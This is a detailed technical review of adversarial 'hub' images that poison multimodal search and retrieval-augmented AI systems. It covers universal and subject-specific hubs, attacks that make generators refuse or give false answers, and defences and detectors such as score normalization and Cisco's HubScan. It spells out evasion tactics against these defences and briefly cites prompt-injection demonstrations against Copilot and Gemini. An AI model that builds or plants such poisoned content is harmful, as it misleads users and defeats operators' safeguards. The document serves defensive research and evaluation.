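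This second effect comes from optimizing the image against the generator's weights until the generator produced "sorry", not from the image being a hub, and it was fragile. When LLaVA was the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat was the generator, accuracy on MultimodalQA fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%, even though the attacker had the weights of both. On WebQA it fell from 20.9% to 11.0%, or from 21.7% to 5.8% if the reranker also used captions. The five-entry attack was about as strong as before, since it only has to fill the places.

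The reranker offered some protection against a single entry on MultimodalQA, but it is hard to say how much. Ha and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to the weights they gave the three parts of the objective. That holds without a reranker, but with one, and with Qwen-VL-Chat in both roles, accuracy after the attack ranged from 0.8% to 31.2% across 14 choices of weights, compared with 46.4% before it. The low end is probably the better guide, because a careful attacker would try several weightings and keep the most effective.

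Ha and colleagues report in their abstract that one entry drove accuracy to 0%, but that figure comes from one configuration on WebQA, where accuracy before the attack was 22.7%. They also found that images optimized only for the retriever transferred poorly to other retrievers, as expected from the hub tests on unfamiliar encoders.

Passing more images to the generator seems to help more against some attacks than others. Ha and colleagues also planted entries that each carried a false answer to one question. The generator gave the false answer for up to 56.8% of questions on MultimodalQA but at most 23.0% on WebQA, where it usually had a genuine image beside the false one. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), a test of pictures edited to show false information, using the top three images instead of one lowered the attack's success only from 70.6% to 63.1% in 180 cases where the edited picture ranked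 first. Neither attack uses hubs, but a retrieved hub that carries a false claim would also compete with the other images passed to the generator.

Adding good matches to the collection may work better than passing more results to the generator. In tests on text, Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran an attack that made a system refuse 85% of the targeted questions. After they added more correct texts to the database, the system refused 3%. The planted texts had mostly dropped out of the results, so the generator seldom received them. Extra images would help against a hub only if they outscored it, which would be hard for ordinary photographs when the queries are text.

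In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five image-text pairs per target query to a database of 481,782 pairs and got the answer they wanted up to 98% of the time. Their attack works at a much larger scale than the globalized attack and lets the attacker choose the answer, but covering a thousand queries would take five thousand entries.

### Hubs for one word or one kind of scene

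A shoe seller gains little from an advert that appears when people search for buses. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built concept-specific hubs using ImageBind and the MS COCO captions. The method is the same as for universal hubs, except that the attacker averages only the captions about the chosen subject.

They defined a subject in two ways. For word-based hubs, they had ChatGPT pick 100 distinctive visual words from the captions and targeted all captions containing a given word. For cluster-based hubs, they used k-means, a standard grouping method, to divide the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters by embedding similarity, and targeted one cluster. A cluster can contain captions with no words in common, such as "mountain climbing" and "camping".

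| Hub | Queries | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Targeted | 28.6% | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Word-based | All captions | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | Targeted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cluster-based | All captions | 8.6% | 15.0% | 18.4% |

Zhang and colleagues started from random gallery photographs, so most of the hubs presumably showed something unrelated to the subject they targeted. A seller targeting searches for shoes could start from a picture of shoes, which would make the attack easier.

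The perfect score for cluster-based hubs is less impressive than it looks because the average cluster has only 25 captions, and the attacker apparently optimized the image against the same captions used to test it.

The spillover matters more, because a hub that ranks first for 8.6% of all captions does so for about 2,150 captions, and at most about 25 of those are in the target cluster. That is roughly 85 captions outside the cluster for each one inside it. The hub ranks first for about 21 times as many captions as the strongest natural hub. Its 8.6% also exceeds the 4.8% reached by hubs that were meant to be universal but built from bird descriptions.

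A hub aimed at 25 captions reaches so many others because it is also fairly similar to captions in general. Let c be the centroid of all captions and m the centroid of the target cluster. For an average cluster, m · c equals ‖c‖², or about 0.206 with ImageBind. A hub pointing exactly along m would therefore have an average similarity to all captions of 0.206 / ‖m‖. If captions within a cluster had an average similarity to each other of 0.6 (an invented but plausible value), ‖m‖ would be 0.77 and the hub would average about 0.27, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary photograph. Such a hub has crossed most of the modality gap, so it needs only a slight match in subject to outrank ordinary photographs.

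Zhang and colleagues treat all captions outside the cluster as unrelated and call the spillover a modest trade-off, but some of those captions may be on the same subject. Each photograph has five captions, so a cluster of 25 covers the equivalent of about five photographs, and dividing the captions into a thousand clusters must split popular subjects across many of them. A hub aimed at one cluster of tennis captions might therefore capture neighbouring tennis clusters too, which would help an advertiser selling rackets. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the extra 2,100 or so captions, so it's unclear whether the hub captured a broad subject or a mix of unrelated ones.

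The cluster-based hubs had a median rank of 24 out of 5,000 over all captions, which suggests an even wider reach. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the row, because other hubs that reached the top ten for 23% to 29% of captions had median ranks between 42 and 61. The hit rates seem safer to use.

The spillover into extra searches does an advertiser no harm, but an attacker trying to stay hidden would not want 2,150 first places to show up in a count of how often each image is retrieved. Concept-specific hubs appeal to attackers mainly because score normalization, a defence that works well against universal hubs, is much less effective against them. A scan restricted to one subject may still find them.

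### A puzzle about the word-based hubs

Word-based hubs are less conspicuous than other hubs, ranking first for only about 50 of 25,000 captions. They also rank first for only 28.6% of the captions they target, and it is hard to see why. A hub built from 100 random captions ranks first for 85.1% of all captions, so presumably for most captions that contain a particular word. Aiming a hub at just those captions should raise its average similarity to them.

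Zhang and colleagues say that the attack works better when the target queries share a broad meaning, which would explain why clusters are easier to target than words. But 100 random captions have even less in common than captions that share a word, and hubs aimed at random captions do far better than hubs aimed at words. Based on the geometry, hubs aimed at words should also cause more spillover than hubs aimed at clusters, since a mixed group of captions has a centroid nearer to the general one, but they cause less.

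Zhang and colleagues repeated the concept-specific attack with substitute texts from the collections they had used for universal hubs, and the results were stranger. For word-based hubs, they chose words that appear in both the substitute texts and the MS COCO captions. They built each hub from the average of the substitute texts containing the word and tested it on the captions containing the same word. For cluster-based hubs, they pooled both sets of texts and divided them into 300 clusters. They then built each hub from the substitute texts in a cluster and tested it on the MS COCO captions in the same cluster. The table gives hit rates at k = 1, with standard deviations for the substitute texts.

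| Source of the sample | Universal hub, all captions | Word-based hub, matching captions | Cluster-based hub, matching captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 85.1% | 28.6% | 100% |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 35.8% ± 6.4 | 67.1% ± 30.0 | 91.1% ± 17.7 |
| AudioCaps (sound) | 10.6% ± 2.8 | 58.9% ± 31.0 | 96.7% ± 8.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8% ± 1.8 | 18.2% ± 20.5 | 71.6% ± 0.0 |

Word-based hubs built from descriptions of sounds did twice as well as those built from the captions themselves. The choice of words may account for some of this difference, because the substitute test counted only shared words and the large standard deviations mean that some words work far better than others. Until someone explains the difference, the 28.6% is a poor guide to how well an attacker could do with a chosen word, and the low spillover is equally uncertain.

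The cluster-based results are better evidence than the 100% result because the hubs were tested on captions not used to build them. They are also more plausible. Descriptions of sounds have a different centre from descriptions of photographs, but a sentence about a barking dog should be fairly close to one about a photograph of a dog. An attacker with no record of users' queries may therefore find it easier to capture one subject than to capture everything.

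The test favors the attacker in one respect. Zhang and colleagues used the real captions to draw the clusters, which an attacker without those captions could not do, and the two collections are by definition close together in any cluster that mixes them. Bird descriptions probably mixed with MS COCO captions in very few places, and the standard deviation of zero suggests there was only one such cluster. Zhang and colleagues also give no spillover figures for the substitute hubs, so it is unclear how specific those hubs are.

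Concept-specific hubs built on ImageBind also worked on OpenCLIP, where word-based hubs ranked first for 26.1% of the targeted captions and cluster-based hubs for 100%. These two models share encoders, and transfer between the other encoders was again much weaker.

Shereen and colleagues also describe a version of their attack that aims one page image at a cluster of questions, so that the system gives the same answer to all of them.

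### Has anyone used a hub image?

Zhang and colleagues argue that people have a financial motive to use hubs, citing the constant efforts of streaming services such as Spotify to stop fake promotion. They don't claim that any of this promotion involved hubs.

In *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*, Cisco security researchers Chang, Habler and Narajala introduce a tool for detecting hubs and write that the risks "aren't theoretical", citing three real-world incidents. *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, the accompanying paper by Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), gives more detail. In one incident, the security company Zenity Labs showed that a single document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give false answers. In another, known as GeminiJack, Noma Security used a shared Google document with hidden instructions to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails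 and files. The third case is a research paper on malware that spreads through text given to AI systems.

All three are demonstrations by researchers, and neither Cisco source describes any of them as involving an image. They may not have involved hubs either. A document with hidden instructions can do its damage after an ordinary search retrieves it, without being a hub, and Habler and colleagues separate these cases from the embedding attacks that their tool looks for. The demonstrations show that planted content can mislead a commercial product once the product has retrieved it, but not that attackers are using hubs.

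Zhang et al., Ha et al. and Habler et al. report no use of a hub image outside an experiment. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a hub in a shop's search results would look like one more bad match. The shop would have no reason to suspect an attack unless it counted how often the same picture came up.

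## Lowering a hub's rank by normalizing scores or processing images

A search system can limit the damage from hubs without identifying them. It can normalize scores by lowering the score of any image that matches queries too readily. Researchers developed normalization for natural hubs, and it stops most universal hubs but few hubs aimed at one subject. The system can also process images before encoding them, or retrain the encoder, so that an attacker's changes to the pixels have less effect.

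### How Querybank Normalization works

A score of 0.35 for a query is stronger evidence of a match if the image usually scores 0.05 than if it usually scores 0.34. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to correct scores without retraining.

The operator first collects a query bank, a stored sample of typical queries b₁, …, b_N, then computes and stores the similarity of every gallery image to every query in the bank. From these similarities the operator compiles an activation set, which contains every image that ranks first for at least one bank query. (The set can also take the top few images for each query, but Bogolin and colleagues took only the first.)

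When a user's query q arrives, the system ranks the gallery as usual and looks at the top image. If that image is not in the activation set, the ranking stands. If it is, the system replaces the score of every gallery image g with

exp(β cos(q, g)) / Σᵢ exp(β cos(bᵢ, g))

and ranks the gallery again. The constant β controls how much the closest bank queries dominate the sum, and Bogolin and colleagues usually set it to 20. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β leaves the order unchanged, so the same ranking follows from

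cos(q, g) − (1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β cos(bᵢ, g)).

Each image therefore has a fixed discount, which is large if the image scores highly with much of the bank.

For example, a user searches a gallery of three images for "a dog running on a beach". The query bank holds three queries, and the scores in this example are invented.

| Image | Bank: "a puppy on the sand" | Bank: "a bus at a stop" | Bank: "a plate of pasta" | Discount | User's query, before | User's query, after |
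|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Bus | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Shoe advert | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The advert ranks first for all three bank queries, so it is the only image in the activation set. It also ranks first for the user's query, so the system applies the discounts, and the dog moves into first place.

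The activation set protects against a bank that is a poor sample. In a test on video search, the correct video ranked first for 14.9% of queries without normalization and for about 17% with a bank from the same collection. With a bank of film descriptions, always applying the discounts cut the figure to 11.6%, while using the activation set to decide when to apply them left it at 14.9%. A bank of a few thousand queries gave most of the benefit. On MS COCO, the method raised the share of queries for which CLIP ranked the correct result first from 30.3% to 34.8%.

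### Versions with fewer queries or a second bank

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, also subtract a fixed discount from each image's score. The discount is the image's average similarity to its k closest bank queries, multiplied by a constant α that the operator tunes. A search index can find those queries without comparing the image with the whole bank, which made the method over 100 times faster than exhaustive search and reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points. With CLIP on MS COCO, the strongest natural hub was retrieved for 162 captions before normalization and 48 after.

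In the three-image example, with k = 2 and α = 0.75, the dog's final score is 0.16 and the advert's is 0.09. With k = 1, the dog's lead shrinks to 0.005. An ordinary photograph also has one or two bank queries that match it well, so a hub stands out less when the discount uses only the nearest queries.

Wang, Jian and Xue (2023), in *Balance Act*, add a second bank made of items like those in the gallery, such as training photographs. They compute one rescaled score from each bank and multiply the two. They argue that an image near the centre of the images is also likely to be near the texts, so similarity to other images helps to reveal a hub. The gain over a single query bank was often small. With one video model, the correct item ranked first for 46.3% of queries without normalization, 48.6% with a query bank and 48.8% with both banks.

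The argument is reasonable for natural hubs, which differ from the average image in no particular direction, but an attacker deliberately moves the image towards the texts. The average ImageBind hub is about 30 degrees from the captions' centre, and the captions' centre is almost at right angles to the images' centre. The hub's average similarity to ordinary photographs can therefore be at most about 0.30, while the average similarity between two ordinary photographs is 0.292. So an image bank would add little or nothing to an adversarial hub's relative discount.

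A newer approach, Sinkhorn normalization, repeatedly rescales the similarities for both queries and gallery items. In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), it raised the share of MS COCO queries for which CLIP ranked a correct item first from 30.5% to 40.8%. Applying the Querybank Normalization formula to every query gave 38.6%. These gains were against natural hubs, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker.

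### Universal hubs under normalization

Zhang and colleagues tested Querybank Normalization on their ImageBind hubs. The attacker built the hubs without taking the defence into account.

| Hub | Queries | k | Hit rate without defence | Hit rate with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All captions | 1 | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Universal | All captions | 10 | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based | Targeted | 1 | 28.6% | 22.9% |
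| Cluster-based | Targeted | 1 | 100% | 95.3% |

With the defence, the universal hub no longer ranks first, and retrieval accuracy recovers. In an earlier version of the test, the correct photograph ranked first for 49.7% of captions with both the hub and the defence present, slightly more than the 48.4% with neither. The hub's median rank fell to about 700 out of 5,000.

That makes the 12.2% left at k = 10 surprising, but the activation set probably explains it. The system applies the discounts only if the top image is in the set. A universal hub ranks first for most bank queries, so few ordinary photographs can enter the set by ranking first. When a photograph outside the set scores slightly higher than the hub for a user's query, the system leaves the ranking unchanged and the hub stays in second place.

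The earlier version's figures fit this explanation closely. Without the defence, the ImageBind hub ranked second to fifth for 10.8% of captions and sixth to tenth for 0.7%. With it, these figures fell only to 9.7% and 0.6%, so about nine tenths of the lower placings remained. With AudioCLIP, where the hub was weaker and more photographs ranked first, only about a third remained. If this explanation is right, the operator could remove most of the remaining placings by admitting the top ten images for each bank query to the set, or by always applying the discounts, with less protection against a bad bank.

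A variant of normalization that takes less computation left the hub with 3.3% of first places and a hit rate of 45.2% at k = 10. The hub still ranked first for about 825 captions, eight times as many as the strongest natural hub did without normalization. Zhang and colleagues had warned that developers might save computation by using only a few bank queries for each image, such as the nearest ones. The three-image example shows why this would weaken the defence.

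Zhang and colleagues also tried to get round full normalization, in the earlier version, by building hubs that were close to users' queries but far from the bank. This failed even when the attacker knew the bank. If c is the centroid of the sampled user queries and b the centroid of the bank, the attacker is maximizing

g · c − α (g · b),

where α here sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the bank. When the bank is a fair sample of users' queries, b and c nearly coincide, and the expression reduces to (1 − α)(g · c). There is then no direction that gets closer to one without getting closer to the other. The researchers expect users' queries and the bank to differ more in a real system, which would give the attacker some room.

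### Why hubs aimed at one subject survive

Concept-specific hubs can survive normalization even when queries in the bank retrieve them. The cluster-based hubs rank first for 8.6% of all captions, so in a bank of 5,000 captions of the same kind, such a hub would rank first for about 430 and would certainly enter the activation set. It survives because the discount is too small. Most of the bank has little to do with the hub's subject, so the discount mainly reflects the hub's moderate similarity to unrelated captions, while its similarity to the targeted captions is far higher.

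A rough calculation shows how much of the bank would have to be about the target subject. Suppose the hub scores 0.66 with captions on its subject and 0.23 with the rest. These values come from the earlier estimate for cluster-based hubs, assuming the hub gets as close to its target as the universal hub did. The calculation also assumes that the correct photograph scores 0.31 with its own caption and 0.25 with others on the subject, and that its scores with unrelated captions follow the bell curve used earlier for large galleries. With β = 20, and leaving out a term that depends only on the bank's size, the scores after the discount are as follows.

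| Share of the bank on the subject | Hub | Correct photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Each of the thousand MS COCO clusters makes up 0.1% of the captions on average. At that share the hub easily outranks the photograph, as it did in the test. The two tie at about 1%, and the photograph ranks higher at 10%. A bank with enough captions about the target subject would therefore probably push the hub below the photograph, but the operator does not know the subject, and a thousand subjects cannot each make up 1% of one bank. The operator could keep a separate bank for each subject and give every image the largest of its discounts. This might work, though it would also penalize an ordinary photograph that suits one subject very well.

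The method of Chowdhury and colleagues avoids the dilution because it uses only the nearest bank queries, but it subtracts only part of the similarity. With α = 0.75, one of the values they used, the hub would still score about 0.17, while a photograph whose similarity to its nearest bank queries averages 0.33 would score 0.06 for its own caption. The two scores become equal only when α is close to 1.

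An attacker has the most freedom when the subject is missing from the bank. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues built hubs for five subjects that MS COCO captions never mention: Amazon, LeBron James, Spotify, the Olympics and Marilyn Monroe. ChatGPT wrote 20 captions for each, ten for building the hub and ten for testing it. With normalization, the hubs ranked first for 98.7% of the test captions on average and for almost none of the ordinary ones. Only the Olympics hub dropped, to 93.4%. Without the defence, it had also ranked first for 13.8% of ordinary captions, by far the most of the five, so normalization would have lowered its scores more.

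A shop could fill its bank with queries from its own search logs, which would cover popular subjects well. The attacker would then do better with rarer subjects, or with a product so new that nobody had searched for it when the shop built the bank.

### From upload to the next update

All these discounts depend on stored similarities, but a newly uploaded image has none and isn't in the activation set. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could upload a hub just after an update, and it would have its full effect until the next one. They call a system that waits to update "lazy" and one that updates at once "diligent". Their tests assume a diligent system, though they doubt that operators could run one in practice, because the computations for a large gallery and a large bank can be "extremely resource-intensive".

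Recomputing every similarity would take a lot of computation, but adding one image takes little. Bogolin and colleagues store one row of similarities per gallery image, so a new upload adds one row and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the bank has 60,000 queries, the largest size they report for video search, and each embedding has 512 numbers. The new row then takes 60,000 × 512, or about 31 million, multiplications. The system must embed the image anyway, which takes about 4.4 billion multiplications with ViT-B/32, one of the smallest CLIP models, so the new row adds less than 1% to the work.

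Storage need not be a problem either. The discount uses only the sum of each image's row, so the operator can keep one number per image and discard the rest. To update the activation set, the system also has to store the best score so far for each bank query, another 60,000 numbers. A new image joins the set if it scores higher than the stored best for at least one query.

It would be sensible to keep photographs displaced by a hub in the set. A full recomputation would remove many of them, which probably lets a universal hub keep its lower-ranked positions. The quick update may therefore protect better than a full recomputation.

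Operators must recompute every image's discount when they change the encoder, and should do so when they replace the bank. For a million images and the same bank, this takes about 31 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The delay that Zhang and colleagues describe occurs if a system makes images searchable before computing their discounts, but an operator can easily compute the discounts first.

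### Transforming images before encoding them

Another kind of defence is meant to disrupt the attacker's changes to the pixels. The system might compress each image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, or reduce the number of colour levels. This mild damage preserves the content of an ordinary photograph but may destroy a hub's precise pattern. In the blurring test by Freiberger and colleagues, the hubs' scores fell more than those of real paintings. The evolved hub, whose patterns were coarser and had more contrast, withstood blurring better than the hubs built with gradients.

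The transformations also make ordinary retrieval less accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that standard transformations lowered recall of the correct photographs at k = 1 by 14.1% on average, whereas normalization slightly raised it. An attacker who expects a transformation can also apply it to the image at every step of the search for a hub, before computing the gradient, so that the search favours changes that survive it. Hubs built this way had a hit rate of 24.6%, down from 85.1% but still about 60 times the share of captions that the strongest natural hub captured with ImageBind.

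Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring randomized smoothing, which would encode many noisy copies of an image and combine the results. This can provably limit how much the output changes when the change to the pixels is small enough. The system would have to run the encoder many times for each image, but only when the image is uploaded.

### Training an encoder to resist hubs

Choosing a newer encoder does not solve the problem by itself. Freiberger and colleagues built hubs for BLIP and SigLIP, two later models with related training methods, and the hubs clearly outscored real photographs on both. A large CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder did somewhat better, as its hubs scored about the same as the photographs.

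They also tried to remove the weakness from a CLIP model by training it further on ImageNet, for one pass through the data. They added a random-noise image and a hub image to every batch and labeled both with a special token that in effect meant the image was not a natural one. After each training step, they ran one round of their evolutionary search to adapt the hub to the changed model.

After retraining, the original hub and the noise images scored well below ordinary photographs, but a hub built from scratch on the retrained model scored about as high as the average photograph of each targeted object. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the training had not suppressed new hubs at all. That seems slightly too strong, because a hub that only equals the average photograph would seldom rank first in a large gallery. Still, the model had mostly learned to reject the hubs used in its training.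 Narrowing the modality gap also weakened old hubs far more than new ones.

The training was light, with a very low learning rate and only one hub per batch. It differed from standard adversarial training, in which the encoder learns from freshly altered versions of its training images so that small pixel changes barely change the embedding. Zhang and colleagues have doubts about adversarial training as a defence against hubs, but the geometry gives it a target to meet.

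With ImageBind, an ordinary photograph's embedding is about 88 degrees from the centre of the caption embeddings. A matching photograph scores 0.311 with its caption. To average that score across all the captions, a photograph's embedding would have to be within about 47 degrees of the centre. If an encoder kept every embedding within 40 degrees of its starting point for any change inside the perturbation bound, a typical altered photograph would therefore stay below that average. The embeddings of the hubs that Zhang and colleagues built must have moved at least 58 degrees.

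Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate, which could lower the scores of correct photographs and let a hub outrank them with a lower score. It also would not stop an attacker who ignores the perturbation bound.

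## How detectors turn retrieval counts into a hub score

A detector tries to identify a hub image so that an operator can inspect and remove it, whereas normalization only lowers the hub's rank. The fullest published design is Cisco's Adversarial Hubness Detector, or HubScan, an open-source scanner that Habler and colleagues released in February 2026. It runs thousands of searches on a stored collection, counts how often each item is retrieved, adds several other signals to the count, and flags the items with the highest totals. It works with four common vector databases and can count results after a reranker has reordered them, so the counts match what users see.

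### Counting hits

Suppose the gallery holds 5,000 images and the scan runs 10,000 queries with k = 20, close to the settings that Habler and colleagues used. The queries return 200,000 results in total, so the average image gets 40 hits, a hit rate of 0.4%. Habler and colleagues cite a figure from Zhang and colleagues for a hub that comes up for 84% of queries. In this scan, such a hub would get 8,400 hits, 210 times the average.

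Habler and colleagues give 2–5% as the expected hit rate for normal documents, which can't be right for a gallery of 5,000 images. The average hit rate is k divided by the number of items, so at k = 20 it is 0.4% for this gallery and 0.002% for a gallery of a million. A rate of 2–5% would be normal only in a gallery of 400 to 1,000 items. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor alarm threshold, and the operator has to compare each item with the rest of the same gallery.

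The scanner weights each hit by w_rank × w_dist, which is larger if the item ranks near the top and its embedding is close to the query's. Habler and colleagues don't give the formulas. If the rank weight were 1/r for an item in place r, and distance didn't matter, the average image would have a weighted count of about 7.2. A hub that always ranked first would keep its count of 8,400, nearly 1,170 times the average. This kind of weighting helps more in detecting hubs that rank first than hubs that usually rank fourth.

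### A z-score that hubs can't distort

A z-score expresses how unusual a count is by dividing its distance from the middle of the data by a measure of spread. The ordinary version uses the mean and the standard deviation, both of which rise when the data include a few enormous values. The scanner uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. To get the MAD, take each item's distance from the median, ignore the sign, and find the median of those distances. Habler and colleagues name the method without printing a formula. The usual one, for an item with count x, is

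z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the bottom of the fraction equal the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose the median count is 30 and the MAD is 15 (invented values, but reasonable for a skewed distribution with a mean of 40). One unit of z is then about 22 hits, so the hub with 8,400 hits has a z-score of 376. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats, which here means more than 141 hits. An item at their "normal" hit rate of 2% would have 200 hits and a score of 7.6, so the scanner would flag it.

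The ordinary z-score would also catch that hub, but it can miss a weaker hub in the same gallery. If the other images' counts have a standard deviation of 40, adding the big hub raises the standard deviation of the whole gallery to about 125. The ordinary z-score of an image with 200 hits then drops from 4 to 1.3, while its median-based score barely changes.

Large numbers of hubs also hide each other. If a share p of the gallery consists of hubs, the weakest of them can't have an ordinary z-score above

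√((1 − p) / p),

however many hits they all get. That limit is 71 for one hub in 5,000 and 9.9 when hubs make up 1% of the gallery, but only 3 when they make up 10%. With a threshold of 5, some hubs must escape once they exceed 3.8% of the gallery. Chang and colleagues make the same point less formally when they explain that mean-and-variance scoring breaks down in a heavily poisoned index.

The choice affects where to set a threshold but not how the items rank, because both versions subtract one number from every count and divide the result by another. An operator who reviews the 20 highest-scoring images would see the same 20 with either version.

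The median can also fail in big galleries. With a million images and 10,000 queries at k = 20, at least 800,000 images get no hits, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero. Habler and colleagues mention "numerical stability guarantees", which presumably replace the zero MAD with another value, but that value would set the scale of every score. To give a million images an average of 40 hits, the operator would need to run two million queries.

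### Which subjects the hits come from

A picture of a famous landmark may get many hits because many people search for that landmark. To separate this from a universal hub, the scanner groups the queries into C clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and measures how widely an item's hits spread over them. If p_c is the share of the item's hits that come from cluster c, the spread is

−Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C.

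This is Shannon entropy, scaled to equal 1 when the hits divide evenly among the clusters and 0 when they all come from one cluster.

Hubs aimed at a single subject score low on this measure, so the scanner can also look for concentration. It assigns queries to subjects, using labels if the collection has them and clusters if not, and computes an item's hit rate within each subject. It then calculates the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure unequal incomes. For n subjects in order from the lowest hit rate to the highest, let S_j be the share of the total that the lowest j subjects account for. Then

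G = (n + 1 − 2 Σ S_j) / n.

In the following example, each of four subjects has 2,500 queries.

| Item | Food hits | Traffic hits | Animal hits | Tennis hits | Spread | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hub aimed at tennis | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary tennis photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Vague photograph, rarely retrieved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

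For the tennis hub, the running shares are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 1, which add up to 1.3, so G is (5 − 2.6) / 4 = 0.60. Neither measure is useful without the retrieval count, because the harmless vague photograph has the same spread as the universal hub, and the ordinary tennis photograph is more concentrated than the tennis hub.

The scanner also computes a separate z-score within each subject and keeps the highest, because a narrow hub can look unremarkable in the overall count. If a subject accounts for 100 of the 10,000 queries and a hub is retrieved for all of them and no others, its overall z-score is only 3.1, even though its hit rate within the subject is 100%.

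But ordinary images on the subject also stand out there. Those 100 queries fill 2,000 places, and if 50 relevant photographs take nearly all the places the hub leaves, they average 38 hits each. The hub has less than three times as many. Most of the gallery gets no hits from these queries, so the median and the MAD are zero again. It would be better to compare the hub with other images on the same subject, but the operator would need to know which images those are.

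Some narrow hubs would show up in an overall scan anyway. Zhang and colleagues' cluster-based hubs reached the top ten for 18.4% of all captions, which would give at least 1,840 hits from 10,000 captions. Their word-based hubs reached the top ten for only 0.7%, or about 70 hits. The count would be somewhat higher at k = 20, but many ordinary images would have as many hits.

### Noise, mixed media and copies

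A hub near the centre of the queries should keep its hits if the queries move slightly. To test this, the scanner adds random noise to each coordinate of every query embedding, rescales the result to length 1 and searches again. An item's stability is its average number of hits over several noisy rounds, divided by its original hit count. A hub that drops from 8,400 hits to an average of 8,350 has a stability of 0.99, and an item that drops from 400 to 300 has a stability of 0.75. To save time, the scanner tests only the 200 items with the highest counts by default.

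The default noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. With 512 coordinates, this turns a query by about 13 degrees but changes each item's similarity to the query by only about 0.01. The ImageBind hubs scored 0.08 higher than the average matching photograph, so noise of this size would rarely push them out of the top 20 and would mostly affect items that were only just inside it. Stability is weak evidence of a hub on its own, because a photograph that is by far the best match for a handful of captions is also stable.

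Habler and colleagues also credit this detector with catching "brittle" hubs, which lose or gain many hits when the queries move. But under their formula, a hub that loses hits gets a low stability score, and the scanner treats high stability as suspicious. To catch brittle hubs, it would have to flag low scores as well.

Another signal counts cross-modal hits, where the query and the item are different kinds of data. The scanner divides an item's cross-modal hits by the total number of searches and computes a median-based z-score from the resulting rates. This could be informative in a collection of both images and texts, where text queries would mostly retrieve texts because of the modality gap, so an image retrieved by thousands of text queries would stand out. In a gallery of images that receives only text queries, every hit is cross-modal, so the signal repeats the overall count.

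The scanner also looks for copies, since an attacker might plant many hubs so that each gets fewer hits. At k = 20 this takes many copies, because 20 can all appear in the same list and get 8,400 hits each, and 40 would still average 4,200. The scanner finds exact copies of text by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the content) and near-copies by the distance between embeddings. It then gives large groups less weight, because they are often harmless boilerplate such as a standard page footer. An attacker could exploit this by planting enough copies to look like boilerplate.

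The scanner may also treat hubs that show different pictures as near-copies. If two ImageBind hubs are each 30 degrees from the captions' centre and deviate from it in unrelated directions, their similarity is about 0.75, compared with an average of 0.292 for two random images. The distance threshold determines whether the scanner groups them together.

### Adding up the signals

The scanner multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. The default weights are as follows.

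| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Hubness z-score (weighted count) | 1.0 |
| Hubness within one subject | 0.5 |
| Cross-modal hits | 0.5 |
| Spread over query clusters | 0.3 |
| Stability under noise | 0.2 |

Habler and colleagues list no separate weight for duplicates, which adjust an item's score instead.

The effect of these weights depends on whether every signal is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which the design leaves optional. Without rescaling, the z-score dominates. In the running example, one unit of z is 22 hits, so a perfect spread score adds as much as seven extra hits would. Spread could then change the order of two items only if their counts were very close.

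With rescaling, the total can't exceed 2.5 and the smaller signals matter more, but an extreme hub can again hide weaker ones, a problem the median-based z-score would otherwise remove. Suppose the scanner divides every z-score by the largest, which is 376. The tennis hub's 7.6 becomes 0.02 and its spread adds 0.3 × 0.42, so these two signals total about 0.15. The vague photograph with four hits gets 0.3 from its spread alone, so it ranks higher.

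Habler and colleagues don't say how they rescale the signals, but they report combined scores of 13 to 17 for planted hubs. Five signals between 0 and 1 can't add up to that much with these weights, so the researchers probably left at least the z-score unscaled in that test.

### A HIGH label in a clean gallery

The scanner labels an item HIGH if its combined score is at or above the 99th percentile of the gallery, MEDIUM if it is at or above the 98th, and LOW otherwise. About 1% of any gallery will therefore get a HIGH label, whether or not anyone has attacked it. That is 50 images out of 5,000, or 10,000 out of a million. If hubs make up more than 1% of the gallery, some must get a lower label.

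By default, the HIGH label goes to the 1% of items with the highest scores. Reviewers can use it to decide where to start, but a report of 50 HIGH items is not evidence of an attack. Operators can change the default percentiles, but any percentile still flags a fixed share of items. A fixed threshold on the score is better for detecting an attack because it can flag nothing, provided the operator has set it using a clean gallery of similar size and the same kind of queries.

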